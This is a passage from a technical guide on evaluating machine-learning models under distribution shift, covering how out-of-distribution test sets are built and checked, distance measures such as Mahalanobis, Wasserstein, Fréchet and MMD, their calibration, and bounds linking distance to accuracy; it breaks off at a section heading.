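Navarro and colleagues also scored each model's stability by comparing its errors with its own errors under the random split. The most stable model was the simplest one, which received no information about the map or other road users and had by far the largest position errors. A model that already performs poorly has little room to get worse, so the size of a drop is hard to interpret without the starting performance. They trained each model only once per benchmark, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

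### Unseen groups inside the training region

A withheld group may still resemble the training data. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) built more than 700 tests from three databases of computed material properties. Each test withheld all materials with a certain attribute, such as a chemical element or a type of crystal symmetry. The models trained on the rest and predicted the withheld materials' formation energy, which is the energy gained or lost when a compound forms from its elements.

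ALIGNN, a neural network that treats a crystal as a graph of atoms, had an R² of 0.996 on a random split of the Materials Project database. When one element was left out of the training data, its R² still exceeded 0.95 in 85% of the tests. The main failures were for hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, with negative R² for the first two. XGBoost, a simpler method based on decision trees, exceeded 0.95 in 68% of the tests. Leaving out a space group, a class of crystal symmetry, was easier than leaving out an element. ALIGNN's R² was above 0.95 for every space group and above 0.98 for 88% of them.

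These high scores are less surprising given that the models' inputs describe each element by properties such as its electronegativity and its row and column in the periodic table. An element left out of training often lies between others that remain. Symmetry classes can also separate near-identical structures. Stretching a cubic crystal slightly puts it into another class, so a training set without cubic crystals may still contain structures very similar to them.

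Li, Rubungo and colleagues estimated how densely the training data surrounded each test material in the model's representation (the next section explains this kind of measurement). When they left magnesium compounds out of training, 76% of those compounds still lay inside the region covered by the training data. The share was 92% when they left out materials with five or more elements, a test that earlier researchers had used as evidence of an emergent ability to generalise. For oxygen it was only 13%. R² was above 0.9 for the oxygen compounds inside the region and close to 0 for those outside.

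Whether a group is new also depends on the model. LLM-Prop, a language model that reads a text description of each crystal, had an R² of 0.981 on the random split but did worst in most of the tests that left out an element. Li, Rubungo and colleagues suggest that it treats each element's symbol as a separate word and so has no information about which elements are alike.

Testing only on easy groups can lead to wrong conclusions about how to improve a model. Errors on materials with five or more elements fell as the training set grew. But for hydrogen compounds in the largest database, increasing the training set from 10,000 to 1,000,000 materials made the error about five times as large. An evaluator who had tested only materials with five or more elements would have recommended collecting more data of the same kind.

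### Corrupting existing inputs

Researchers can also change the inputs and keep the labels. The best-known example is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. They added noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts, at five levels of intensity, to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. Each photograph exists in a clean and a corrupted version, so an evaluator can identify which of a model's answers the corruption changed.

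ImageNet-C is now mainly of historical interest as an OOD test. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that models trained on web images have already seen blur, noise and compression artefacts, so high accuracy may only mean that the test is no longer OOD. LAION-C instead uses six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. It could also stop being OOD now that its images and code are public, and Li, Klein and colleagues ask developers not to train on it.

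Results on such a benchmark are useful for comparing models, or for finding the intensity at which a given model starts to fail. They don't estimate accuracy in use, because the average depends on the intensities chosen. Li, Klein and colleagues set the highest intensities so that either people or a standard model did no better than chance. Milder settings would have raised every model's average.

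### Collecting a fresh test set

A fresh test set repeats the original collection procedure with new examples. The classic case is ImageNetV2, from 2019, which Recht and colleagues tried to make as difficult as ImageNet. They showed each candidate photograph from Flickr to about ten annotators and recorded the *selection frequency*, the share of annotators who accepted the label. They then chose new images whose selection frequencies matched those of ImageNet. Models were still 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet.

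Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found an error in the matching. Ten annotators give only a noisy estimate. Most Flickr candidates were worse than the ImageNet images, so a candidate with a high score was more likely to have been lucky. They illustrate this with a simplified model in which true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in ImageNet and Beta(α, β) among the candidates. With n annotators per image, the matched set is a mixture:

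n/(n + α + β) × ImageNet distribution + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × candidate distribution

For α = β = 2 and n = 10, only 71% of the mixture has the intended distribution. The mixture's mean selection frequency is 57% instead of 60%, even though the measured values match perfectly.

Engstrom and colleagues then showed images from both sets to new annotators, 40 per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. After they corrected for the bias, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7 ± 1.0 point drop remained unexplained. Most of the apparent failure to generalise therefore came from harder or more doubtful images. Anyone who matches two datasets on a noisy measurement should check the match with new measurements, because the datasets will always appear to match on the old ones.

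### Generating data from a known process

With generated data, the evaluator can choose which factor changes. In the usual method, which Yu and colleagues describe, the evaluator draws a causal graph with a node for the environment, adds arrows from that node to the variables that should shift, and writes an equation for each variable. The earlier example with a stable cause X₁ and an unstable effect X₂ came from such a graph. The correct answer in that example is known in advance, but real data may not follow the equations.

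More realistic generators start from real material. In *GIFTBench*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2026) produced 115,013 manipulated photographs to test models that find the altered region. They labelled each photograph by the editing technique, the part of the scene that changed, the type of edit, and whether it combined several edits. Existing datasets usually differ from one another in several of these respects at once. To prevent leakage, they assigned the original photographs to training or test before generating anything, and kept every edited version in the same set as its original.

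Even here, the factors are not fully separate. Background edits tend to cover larger areas and have fainter edges than object edits, so a drop in performance on background edits may be due to their size. Dou and colleagues therefore describe their results as patterns associated with each factor, not as the effect of changing one factor at a time.

### Checking labels, solvability and difficulty

However the test data is built, the labels should be equally reliable in the ID and OOD datasets. Suppose a binary classifier is right 95% of the time on both, but 2% of the ID labels and 10% of the OOD labels are wrong, at random. The measured accuracy is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 93.2% on the ID data and 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86.0% on the OOD data. The apparent loss of 7.2 points comes entirely from the difference in label error rates. To detect this, the evaluator can mix random samples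 from both datasets and have the same people relabel them without knowing which dataset each example came from.

The task must also remain solvable. To see how much information the LAION-C distortions left intact, Li, Klein and colleagues trained a model on 336,000 distorted images. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on images cut into vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on images covered with stickers. At least two thirds of the sticker images were therefore solvable, and the rest may have been too. A model trained on distorted images can exploit quirks of the distortion, so they also tested 19 people. The best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions, which suggests that human accuracy is no longer an upper limit for models.

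Finally, the OOD set may be harder or easier than the ID set for reasons unrelated to the shift. Testing models that did not receive the training in question can reveal this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trained small language models to infer a rule from examples. The training raised Qwen3-4B's score from 29.3% to 64.7% on ID tasks and from 53.3% to 63.0% on OOD tasks. The gain was about 35 points on the ID tasks and 10 on the OOD tasks, so much less of the improvement carried over than the similar final scores suggest. Relative difficulty also varies between models. GPT-5 scored lower on the OOD tasks than on the ID tasks.

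### How many domains and examples are enough

A large test set from one domain gives a precise estimate of accuracy for that domain only. In Fomin's results, the classifier was 82.6% accurate on a held-out collection of 10,000 emails from the company Enron. The standard error is 0.38 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 81.9% to 83.3%. This interval applies only to emails from the same collection.

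Accuracy on the 17 held-out datasets ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%, with a mean of 80.6% and a standard deviation of 16.4 points. If accuracies are roughly normally distributed across datasets, the difference between any two has a standard deviation of √2 × 16.4, or 23 points. An evaluator who had seen only the Enron result should therefore expect accuracy on the next dataset to be within about 45 points of it, or anywhere from 37% to 100%. In practice, they could not even calculate this range, because a single domain provides no estimate of the spread.

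With all 17 results, the 95% interval for the mean is 80.6 ± 8.4%. The interval for one new dataset is still 80.6 ± 36%, cut off at 100%. These figures are approximate, partly because accuracy means the share of attacks caught in some datasets and the share of harmless prompts accepted in others. A simpler calculation works without assuming a normal distribution: if the next domain is drawn in the same way as the previous k, the probability that it gives the lowest score so far is 1/(k + 1). This is 50% after one held-out domain and 5.6% after 17. It falls to 5% after 19.

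Extra domains are therefore usually worth more than extra examples. If τ is the standard deviation between domains and p the typical accuracy, the mean over k domains with n examples each has a standard error of about

√(τ²/k + p(1 − p)/(kn))

If mean accuracy across domains is p = 0.8 with a standard deviation of τ = 0.164, 5,000 labels from a single domain estimate that mean with a standard error of 16.4 percentage points. Taking 500 labels from each of ten domains reduces the standard error to 5.2 points.

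The number of examples still matters for conclusions about a single domain. At an accuracy of 90%, a margin of ±3 points requires about 400 independent examples and a margin of ±1 point about 3,500. Images of the same person are not independent. *Beyond the Fold* (2026), which tests the recognition of facial movements, accounts for this by resampling people rather than individual images 1,000 times and recalculating the difference between the training datasets and the held-out one each time. A 95% interval that excludes zero indicates a real difference for that held-out dataset, but it does not predict how large the difference will be for another.

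## Measuring how far the test data lie from the training data

Data from a new hospital may differ from the training data slightly or in almost every image, and a distance between the two datasets measures how much they differ. The Mahalanobis and Wasserstein distances are the best known, and they can rank the same shifts in opposite orders. Most distances compare only the inputs, so they are zero under a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, even if every label changes.

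### The Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point x lies from the mean μ of a dataset, in units of the data's own spread. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The distance is

M(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

With one feature, the Mahalanobis distance M is the number of standard deviations between a point x and the training mean. With several, M accounts for the standard deviation in each direction. For example, suppose the training data are Gaussian with mean (0, 0) and two uncorrelated features with standard deviations 2 and 0.5. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the mean, but M is 2/2 = 1 for the first and 2/0.5 = 4 for the second.

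The squared distance is also a sum over the principal directions uᵢ of the data, each divided by the variance λᵢ in that direction:

M(x)² = Σᵢ (uᵢᵀ(x − μ))² / λᵢ

Under Mahalanobis distance, a small deviation in a direction where the training data hardly vary can outweigh a large one in a direction where they vary more. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) found that for one image network, most of the information that separated out-of-distribution images from in-distribution ones lay in the low-variance directions.

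An evaluator can score a whole test set by the distance between the two means, M(μ_Q), or by the average of M² over all test points. The average also depends on the spread of the test data:

E_Q[M(X)²] = M(μ_Q)² + tr(Σ⁻¹ Σ_Q)

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. For data from the training distribution, the average equals the number of features, d. It falls below d if the test data are more concentrated than the training data. In the example, halving both standard deviations would lower it from 2 to 0.5, so a low average does not prove that the distributions match.

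Training data with several classes form several clusters, which a single mean and covariance describe badly. Suppose two equally large classes have their means at (−5, 0) and (5, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The point (0, 0) lies at the overall mean but 5 standard deviations from either class mean. The class-wise Mahalanobis distance therefore uses the nearest class mean instead of the overall mean. Evaluators usually give all classes the same covariance matrix, estimated from each training point's deviation from its own class mean.

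The relative Mahalanobis distance is the squared distance to the nearest class minus the squared distance to the overall mean. In the two-class example, the overall variance is 26 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The point (5, 4) has a squared class distance of 16 and a squared overall distance of 16.96, so its relative distance is −0.96. The class centre (5, 0) has the same relative distance, 0 − 0.96 = −0.96. A deviation along the second axis, which does not separate the classes, therefore cancels out. Janiak and colleagues found that the relative distance was better at detecting foreign images in most settings. It is less suitable for measuring the effect of a new scanner, because the scanner may change images in ways unrelated to the diagnosis.

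### The Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance treats a distribution as a quantity of mass and asks how far that mass must move to form the other distribution. A *coupling* γ is a plan for the move. It specifies how much mass goes from each training point x to each test point x′, using up all the mass of P and producing exactly Q. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *A View on Out-of-Distribution Identification from a Statistical Testing Theory Perspective*, give the general definition:

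W_p(P, Q) = inf_γ ( E_γ ‖x − x′‖^p )^(1/p)

The symbol inf denotes the smallest value that any plan achieves. With p = 1, this is the least average distance that the mass must travel. Suppose two training images have brightness 0 and 1, and two test images have brightness 1 and 3. One plan moves 0 to 1 and 1 to 3. Another keeps 1 in place and moves 0 to 3. Both have an average distance of 1.5, so W₁ = 1.5. With p = 2, the first plan gives √2.5 ≈ 1.58 and the second gives √4.5 ≈ 2.12, so W₂ ≈ 1.58.

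W₂ squares the distances, so it gives long moves more weight than W₁ does. If all training images lie at one point, 1% of the test images lie 100 units away and the rest lie at that same point, W₁ is 1 and W₂ is 10. If every test image lies 1 unit away, both are 1. A few corrupted files can therefore dominate W₂.

For two Gaussian distributions, W₂ has a closed form:

W₂² = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + tr( Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P^½ Σ_Q Σ_P^½)^½ )

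The first term is the squared difference between the means, in the original units, and the second compares the spreads. If the features are uncorrelated in both datasets, the second term is the squared difference between each feature's standard deviations in the two datasets, summed over all features.

Caron and colleagues prefer the Wasserstein distance to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure that compares two densities point by point. If the distributions do not overlap, the divergence is infinite whether the gap between them is 1 unit or 100, while the Wasserstein distance increases with the gap.

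### Fréchet distance, maximum mean discrepancy and domain classifiers

The *Fréchet distance* applies the Gaussian formula to any two datasets, using only their means and covariances. Researchers usually report its square, W₂². The Fréchet Inception Distance, which uses features from the Inception-v3 network, is the standard measure of how realistic generated images are. Computing the Fréchet distance doesn't require matching individual points, but it can miss differences in the shape of the distributions. Suppose a feature has a standard normal distribution in the training data and takes only the values −1 and 1, equally often, in the test data. Both distributions have mean 0 and variance 1, so the Fréchet distance is 0, but the true W₂ is 0.64.

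A distance calculated on all classes together also responds to label shift. If images with and without pneumonia form two tight clusters 10 units apart, and the share with pneumonia rises from 10% in the training data to 50% in the test data, W₁ is 4, although neither kind of image has changed. Comparing each class separately avoids this but requires labels. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) calculates the Fréchet distance between training and field recordings for each class, then averages the results.

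*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares the average similarity of points within each dataset with the average similarity between datasets. With the usual similarity function, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2h²), it is

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where x and x′ come from P, and y and y′ from Q. The bandwidth h sets the scale at which two points count as similar. In principle, MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical, but a badly chosen h can make a real difference almost invisible. *The Importance of Encoder Choice* (2026) therefore averages over six bandwidths from about 0.14 to 55.

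A *domain classifier* is a model trained to distinguish training inputs from test inputs. If its error rate on new examples is ε, the *proxy A-distance* is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 for guessing and 2 for perfect separation. *SIMSHIFT* (2025), a benchmark for neural networks that imitate physical simulations, uses this distance to check three grades of shift, from easy to hard. The network that distinguished NIH from Mount Sinai radiographs was a domain classifier with a proxy A-distance close to 2. Once separation is nearly perfect, the distance cannot grow much, however large the shift becomes.

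| Measure | What it detects | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance between means | A moved mean, relative to the training spread | Changes in spread or shape | Inverting a d × d matrix |
| Mean squared Mahalanobis distance of points | A moved mean or a wider spread | Changes in spread that cancel out | The same |
| Wasserstein distance | Any change in the distribution | Small moves in features with little spread | Matching the points of both datasets |
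| Fréchet distance | Changes in means and covariances | Other differences in shape | The square root of a d × d matrix |
| MMD | Any change, in principle | Changes at scales far from h | Comparing every pair of points |
| Domain classifier | Any difference the classifier can learn | The size of the gap after full separation | Training another model |

### Three shifts compared

Three shifts of the Gaussian training data with standard deviations 2 and 0.5 can show how the measures differ. Shift A moves the mean by (2, 0), along the wide direction. Shift B moves it by (0, 2), along the narrow direction. Shift C keeps the mean the same and doubles both standard deviations.

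| Measure | Shift A | Shift B | Shift C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance between means | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Mean squared Mahalanobis distance of points (2 for training data) | 3 | 18 | 8 |
| W₁ | 2 | 2 | 1.71 |
| W₂ | 2 | 2 | 2.06 |
| Fréchet distance (W₂²) | 4 | 4 | 4.25 |
| MMD, h = 1 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| MMD, h = 10 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Accuracy of the best possible domain classifier | 69% | 98% | 74% |

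A and B both move all the mass 2 units, so their Wasserstein distances are equal. The Mahalanobis distance between means is four times as large for B because B shifts the data along the narrow axis, where a 2-unit deviation is rare, while A shifts them along the wide axis, where it is ordinary. The classifier results also separate the two shifts, with training and test points overlapping heavily under A and hardly at all under B.

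Under C, the distance between means is 0. The closed form gives W₂ = √((4 − 2)² + (1 − 0.5)²) ≈ 2.06, slightly more than for the other two. The mean squared distance of points rises from 2 to 8 because each feature's variance is four times the training variance. The best classifier assigns points far from the centre to the test data and is right 74% of the time. A linear classifier, whose boundary is a straight line, would be right at most 58% of the time.

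The MMD comparison of A and B also depends on the bandwidth h. With h = 1, MMD is about twice as large for B as for A, and with h = 10 it is nearly the same for both.

Reporting two numbers can help, because no single number distinguishes all three cases. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026) gives the mean shift divided by the overall spread of the ID data, and the change in the covariance matrix divided by the size of the ID covariance matrix. By these measures, A and B both have a mean shift of 0.97 and no covariance shift, while C has a mean shift of 0 and a covariance shift of 3. An evaluator would still need a Mahalanobis distance or a domain classifier to separate A from B.

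### Choosing the space

The whole measurement takes five steps:

1. Choose the space in which to compare the data: the raw inputs, the representation of the model under test or that of an independent encoder, meaning another network that turns inputs into vectors.
2. Scale the features using the training data only, and apply the same scaling to the test data.
3. Draw equally large samples from both datasets. Use the same sample size for every comparison, and keep all images of a patient in one sample.
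4. Compute the distance on several random samples, and report the average and the variation.
5. Compute the same distance between two sets of ID data as a baseline.

Measuring distance on raw inputs works well for tables with a few meaningful columns but poorly for images. Moving a radiograph a few pixels to the left changes most pixel values without changing anything that matters to a doctor. Even in a table, *SIMSHIFT* warns, differences in input values may be a poor guide to how hard a shift is for a model. It computes the proxy A-distance on the simulated outputs instead, which is possible only if the evaluator has the correct outputs for the test cases.

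Distance in the model's own representation measures how different the inputs are after the model has processed them. But the scale differs between models, so a smaller distance for one model does not mean a smaller shift. A model may also have discarded the feature that changed. For example, if a classifier represents only the colour of a digit, the distance would be zero for test digits with new shapes in the old colours.

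An independent encoder allows the same distance measure to be used for every model, but it can miss some kinds of change. In *HistoFID*, Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) compared six encoders on microscope images of breast tissue. They altered 1,000 images in 25 ways and measured the Fréchet distance between the original and altered versions. On a scale from 0 for an encoder's least disruptive change to 1 for its most disruptive, rotating the images by 90 degrees scored 0.01 with the encoder CONCH and 0.36 with Phikon-v2. Blurring them scored 0.22 with CONCH and 0.03 with Phikon-v2. Blur is therefore the larger of the two shifts with CONCH but the smaller with Phikon-v2. Neither result is wrong, because the encoders retain different information.

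The choice of encoder can also change a conclusion. Bhat and colleagues measured the distance from real tissue images to the output of each of two image generators, CytoSyn and PixCell-256. CytoSyn had the smaller distance with five of the six encoders but not with the sixth.

Rescaling the features can reverse the ranking of two shifts even when the encoder stays the same. In the three-shift example, dividing each feature by its training standard deviation makes W₂ equal to 1 for A, 4 for B and 1.41 for C, so B replaces C as the largest shift. If the features are uncorrelated, this scaling also makes W₂ for the Gaussian shifts A and B equal to the Mahalanobis distance between the training and test means.

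For generated text, the choice of feature space affected rankings more than the choice of distance formula. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) ranked text generators using four distances, including MMD and the Fréchet distance, with each of five language encoders. Within one encoder, the four rankings were almost the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.97. Changing the encoder substantially changed the ranks of several generators. However, the study first rescaled the encoders' features to equal variance in every direction, which removes the kind of disagreement seen between A and B, so the formulas would probably agree less on unscaled features.

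The evaluator must also decide what counts as one data point. A tissue slide contains thousands of image tiles, and pooling them discards the information about which tiles came from the same slide. Bhat and colleagues built two groups of slides that contained the same tiles overall, distributed differently among the slides. A distance between pooled tiles cannot reflect this difference. The distance rose about 320-fold with one encoder that summarises a whole slide as a single vector. For a model that diagnoses patients, the natural unit is often the patient.

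### Why two samples from the same distribution are not at distance zero

Evaluators have to estimate the Wasserstein distance from samples. Two samples from the same distribution contain different points, so the estimate is positive even though the true distance is 0. In many dimensions, this error can be larger than the shift. For example, two random points from a standard Gaussian with 1,000 features are about √2,000, or 45, apart. If two samples of 1,000 points are drawn from this Gaussian, each point in one is typically more than 40 from the nearest point in the other, so the estimated distance between the samples is also over 40.

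Adding data reduces the bias in the estimated distance very slowly, in proportion to N^(−1/d) for N points with d features (Chen and Xia, 2026, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*). Halving the bias takes 2^d times as many points, which is 1,024 times as many with ten features and about a million times as many with twenty. These figures can be too high, because representations often vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates. *Geometry-Aware Optimal Transport* (2026) estimates this smaller number, the intrinsic dimension, and then combines distances computed from n and 2n points to cancel part of the bias.

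Computing the best coupling exactly is also slow for large samples. *Entropic optimal transport* makes the problem easier by adding a penalty:

W_β(P, Q) = inf_γ { E_γ ‖x − x′‖ + β H(γ | P⊗Q) }

H is the relative entropy between the plan γ and one that pairs training and test points at random. A positive β favours plans that spread each point's mass over several destinations, and the fast Sinkhorn algorithm can find the best one. With β = 0, the formula gives W₁. The result increases with β, so the penalty adds error on top of the sampling error. On 10,000 coloured digits from each of two domains, Chen and Xia's computation took 15.1 seconds with β = 0.001 and 6.8 seconds with β = 0.2. Their distance estimates varied by only about 1% over that range. Since β has the same units as the distance, a value that works for one representation may be too large for another.

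To reduce the sampling bias, Chen and Xia estimate it from the data and subtract it. They split the training sample S into halves S′ and S″ and the test sample T into halves T′ and T″. They then compute

W_deb = | ½W(S′, T′)² + ½W(S″, T″)² − ½W(S′, S″)² − ½W(T′, T″)² |^½

where each W is an entropic distance. The first two terms contain both the shift and the sampling bias. The last two compare halves of the same dataset, so they contain only the bias.

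If both distances between training and test halves are 43.2 and both distances within a dataset are 42, the debiased estimate is √(43.2² − 42²), or about 10. The ordinary estimate would be 43.2, and subtracting 42 from it would give 1.2. The distances are squared before subtracting because, in many dimensions, the random differences between points are almost perpendicular to the shift, so the two combine as in Pythagoras' theorem. In simulations with 70-feature Gaussian data, the debiased estimate stayed close to the true distance for small and large shifts.

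Chen and Xia prove that the corrected estimate converges to the true distance for β = 0, but they run the method with positive values. Random error can also make the sum negative before its absolute value is taken, which produces a spurious positive distance. An evaluator therefore still needs a baseline from ID data.

Estimates of the Fréchet distance are also biased upward, though less so. The bias is about c/N, where N is the number of points per dataset and c depends on the covariance of the features, and therefore on the encoder. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) analyses the bias by expanding the covariance term of the formula in powers of the estimation error. An estimate of 12 with 5,000 points per dataset and 10 with 10,000 would imply a true distance of 8 if the bias were exactly c/N. Domain classifiers tend to underestimate the distance, since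 a classifier trained on too few examples may miss a real difference.

### Why Mahalanobis distances can be unreliable

The Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of an estimated covariance matrix. With 2,000 features, that matrix has about two million distinct entries. It has no inverse unless there are more training points than features, and the inverse is inaccurate unless there are many more.

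Mahalanobis distance can make ordinary test data look foreign when the mean and covariance are estimated from too few training points. Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) demonstrated this with simulated Gaussian data in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*. For Gaussian data in d dimensions, if the mean and covariance are fitted to n training points, the average squared distance of new points from the same distribution is about d · n/(n − d). With d = 2,000 and n = 5,000, that is about 3,300, compared with 2,000 if the true mean and covariance were used. In their simulation, the method could recognise a foreign point only if its unsquared distance was above 62. With 20,000 training points, the limit fell to 50.

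A whole test set is easier to assess than a single point. Maciejewski and colleagues moved the mean of the foreign data by 8 standard deviations and still could not separate individual points with n = 5,000. The shift adds only 64 to a true squared distance of about 2,000, which has a standard deviation of 63. The mean of 5,000 test points would easily reveal the same shift, because the random differences largely average out.

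An evaluator can stabilise the estimate by using one covariance matrix for all classes, or by ignoring correlations and keeping only the variance of each feature. Maciejewski and colleagues tested these versions and the plain Euclidean distance on two image networks, and none was best in every test. One network was trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The variance-only version separated familiar images from pictures of house numbers with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.75 for the Euclidean distance. When the unfamiliar images were photographs of other objects, the Euclidean distance did better, at 0.73 compared with 0.70.

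Another option is to measure how densely the training data surround each test point, as Li, Rubungo and colleagues did for crystals. The *local outlier factor* compares the density around a point with the density around its nearest neighbours. It is close to 1 inside the data and higher outside, and it does not assume that the data are Gaussian. In a simulation with 2,000 features and 2,000 training points, it had an AUC above 0.8, while the Mahalanobis distance did no better than chance. This is an extreme case, because 2,000 points are too few to determine the covariance matrix that the Mahalanobis distance uses. With 20,000 points, the two methods gave closer results.

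Real classes are often not Gaussian either. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that the lengths of representation vectors vary much more than a Gaussian with a shared covariance allows, and that the spread differs between classes. As a result, out-of-distribution images with short vectors can go undetected. The paper proposes dividing every vector by its length before any other computation. Janiak and colleagues divided by a power of the length instead and found that the best power depended on the network and the dataset.

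How well the distance detects foreign images also depends on the network. Janiak and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. Using the power-scaled version of the distance, the detector wrongly accepted 25% of foreign images with a large network pretrained on a bigger collection, and 46% with a smaller network of the same type trained only on ImageNet.

The measured distance can also depend on which layer of the network supplies the features. Early layers of an image classifier keep much of the colour and texture, while the last layers keep mainly what separates the training classes. Images from a new scanner may therefore lie far from the training data in an early layer and close to them in a late one. An evaluator should choose the layer before seeing the results and report it with the distance.

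### Placing a distance between a floor and a ceiling

A raw distance means little on its own because its scale depends on the encoder. Bhat and colleagues drew two separate samples of 25,000 tiles from the same collection of slides and computed the Fréchet distance between them. With the same tiles and formula, the distance was 5.9 with one encoder and 175.2 with another. The distance between two sets of ID data serves as a *floor*. If a test set's distance from the training data is close to that floor, the test set is indistinguishable by this measure from more data of the same kind.

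*The Importance of Encoder Choice* subtracts the floor, the MMD between two held-out sets, from the MMD between the training and test sets. A positive result means the training data lie further from the test data than ordinary held-out data do. But the result is still in the encoder's own units. Bhat and colleagues found that subtracting the floor barely improved the agreement between encoders, whereas dividing by it improved agreement considerably.

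The distance from their own slides to a public collection was 16 to 17 times the floor for three encoders and 7 to 8 times for the other three. Virchow2 had the largest raw distance of the six, about 1,330, but one of the smallest ratios to the floor, 7.6. Phikon-v2 had the smallest raw distance, about 98, and a ratio of 16.6.

The ratio of a distance to its floor still depends on the distance formula. On one dataset in *VIBE* (2025), a benchmark for search systems, the distance between stored documents and user queries was about 95 times the floor for MMD but only 14 times for the Fréchet distance. Neither ratio measures the absolute size of the shift.

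Adding a *ceiling*, the distance to clearly unrelated data, gives the scale a second fixed point:

calibrated distance = (measured distance − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The result is 0% for held-out data from the same source and 100% for the unrelated data. In *Watch and Learn*, Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on artificial puzzles and tested them on other benchmarks. They used this percentage scale to check whether a model had merely memorised its training images. They turned each image into a vector of length 1 with an independent encoder, SigLIP, and measured the distance between the centres of the datasets. A held-out part of each training source set the 0% point, and COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, set the 100% point.

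Most benchmarks were at a distance of 70% to 170% from the nearest training source, so some were further away than the photographs. Tasks based on CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes with simple objects, were at a distance of only 8% from the CLEVR images used in training. In these tasks, 93% of the images had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with at least one training image, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Shabtay and colleagues excluded these tasks from the evaluation.

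The percentage depends heavily on which dataset sets the ceiling. Suppose the distance between two groups of NIH patients, which serves as the floor, is 0.05, and the distance from NIH to Indiana is 0.20. If the ceiling is the distance from NIH to holiday photographs, 1.55, Indiana lies 10% of the way from floor to ceiling. If it is the distance to X-rays of hands, 0.35, Indiana lies 50% of the way. The hand X-rays are more informative here, because almost any two sets of chest X-rays would look close together compared with holiday photographs. The distance between two training hospitals is another useful reference, since it shows how much variation the training data already contain.

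The floor, which is the distance between two random halves of the training data, is too low if images of the same patient make the halves too similar. It also varies from one random split to the next, so an evaluator should repeat the split many times. Caron and colleagues use such repeated splits to test for shift. They count a new batch as shifted if its distance from the training data exceeds, for example, 95% of the distances between parts of the training data. They also prove that the test eventually detects a large enough shift, but the proof assumes that sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. This assumption is reasonable for Gaussians fitted to a few features, as in their first experiment, but not for Wasserstein distances between raw samples with many features.

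With enough data, even a trivial shift exceeds the threshold, so the evaluator should report the distance as well as the test result. Calibration does not fix a measure that does not capture the relevant change. For example, shift C doubles the spread without moving the centre, so it would score close to 0% on a scale based on the distance between centres.

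## What a distance says about accuracy

The distance between two sets of inputs limits how much a model's error can change from one to the other, but only if both datasets follow the same labelling rule and the model's loss changes gradually from one input to the next. Without those conditions, accuracy can fall sharply even when the distance is zero. A large distance also doesn't necessarily mean that accuracy will fall.

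### The Lipschitz–Wasserstein bound

Suppose one rule g gives the correct label for every input in both datasets, and let e(x) = ℓ(f(x), g(x)) be the model's loss on input x. Suppose also that this loss changes by at most L per unit of distance:

|e(x) − e(x′)| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

The smallest L that works is the *Lipschitz constant* of e. Now take any plan γ that moves the training distribution P onto the test distribution Q, as in the definition of the Wasserstein distance. Its starting points follow P and its end points follow Q, so the difference in expected loss is the average change along the moves:

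R_Q(f) − R_P(f) = E_γ[e(x′) − e(x)] ≤ L · E_γ‖x − x′‖

This holds for every plan, including the cheapest one, whose average distance is W₁. Therefore

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + L · W₁(P, Q)

With L = 0.02 and W₁ = 2, the expected loss can rise by at most 0.04. Swapping P and Q in the argument shows that it can also fall by at most 0.04, so the bound limits the size of the change but not its direction. In the earlier tweet example, a larger share of long tweets lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. The reverse shift has the same distance but raises accuracy by 7.5 points.

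The 0–1 loss does not fit this bound well, because it jumps from 0 to 1 where the model starts to be wrong, which makes L infinite. A different argument handles error rates directly. If the average move is W₁, at most a share W₁/r of the cases can move further than r. Every other misclassified test case started within r of its end point, so

error rate under Q ≤ (share of cases from P with a misclassified input within distance r) + W₁/r

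If W₁ is 0.1 and 4% of cases from P have a misclassified input within distance 1, the error rate under Q is at most 14%. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) shows how to estimate such a share from the training data alone, for support vector regression and related methods. The evaluator must still know or assume the distance between P and Q.

### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

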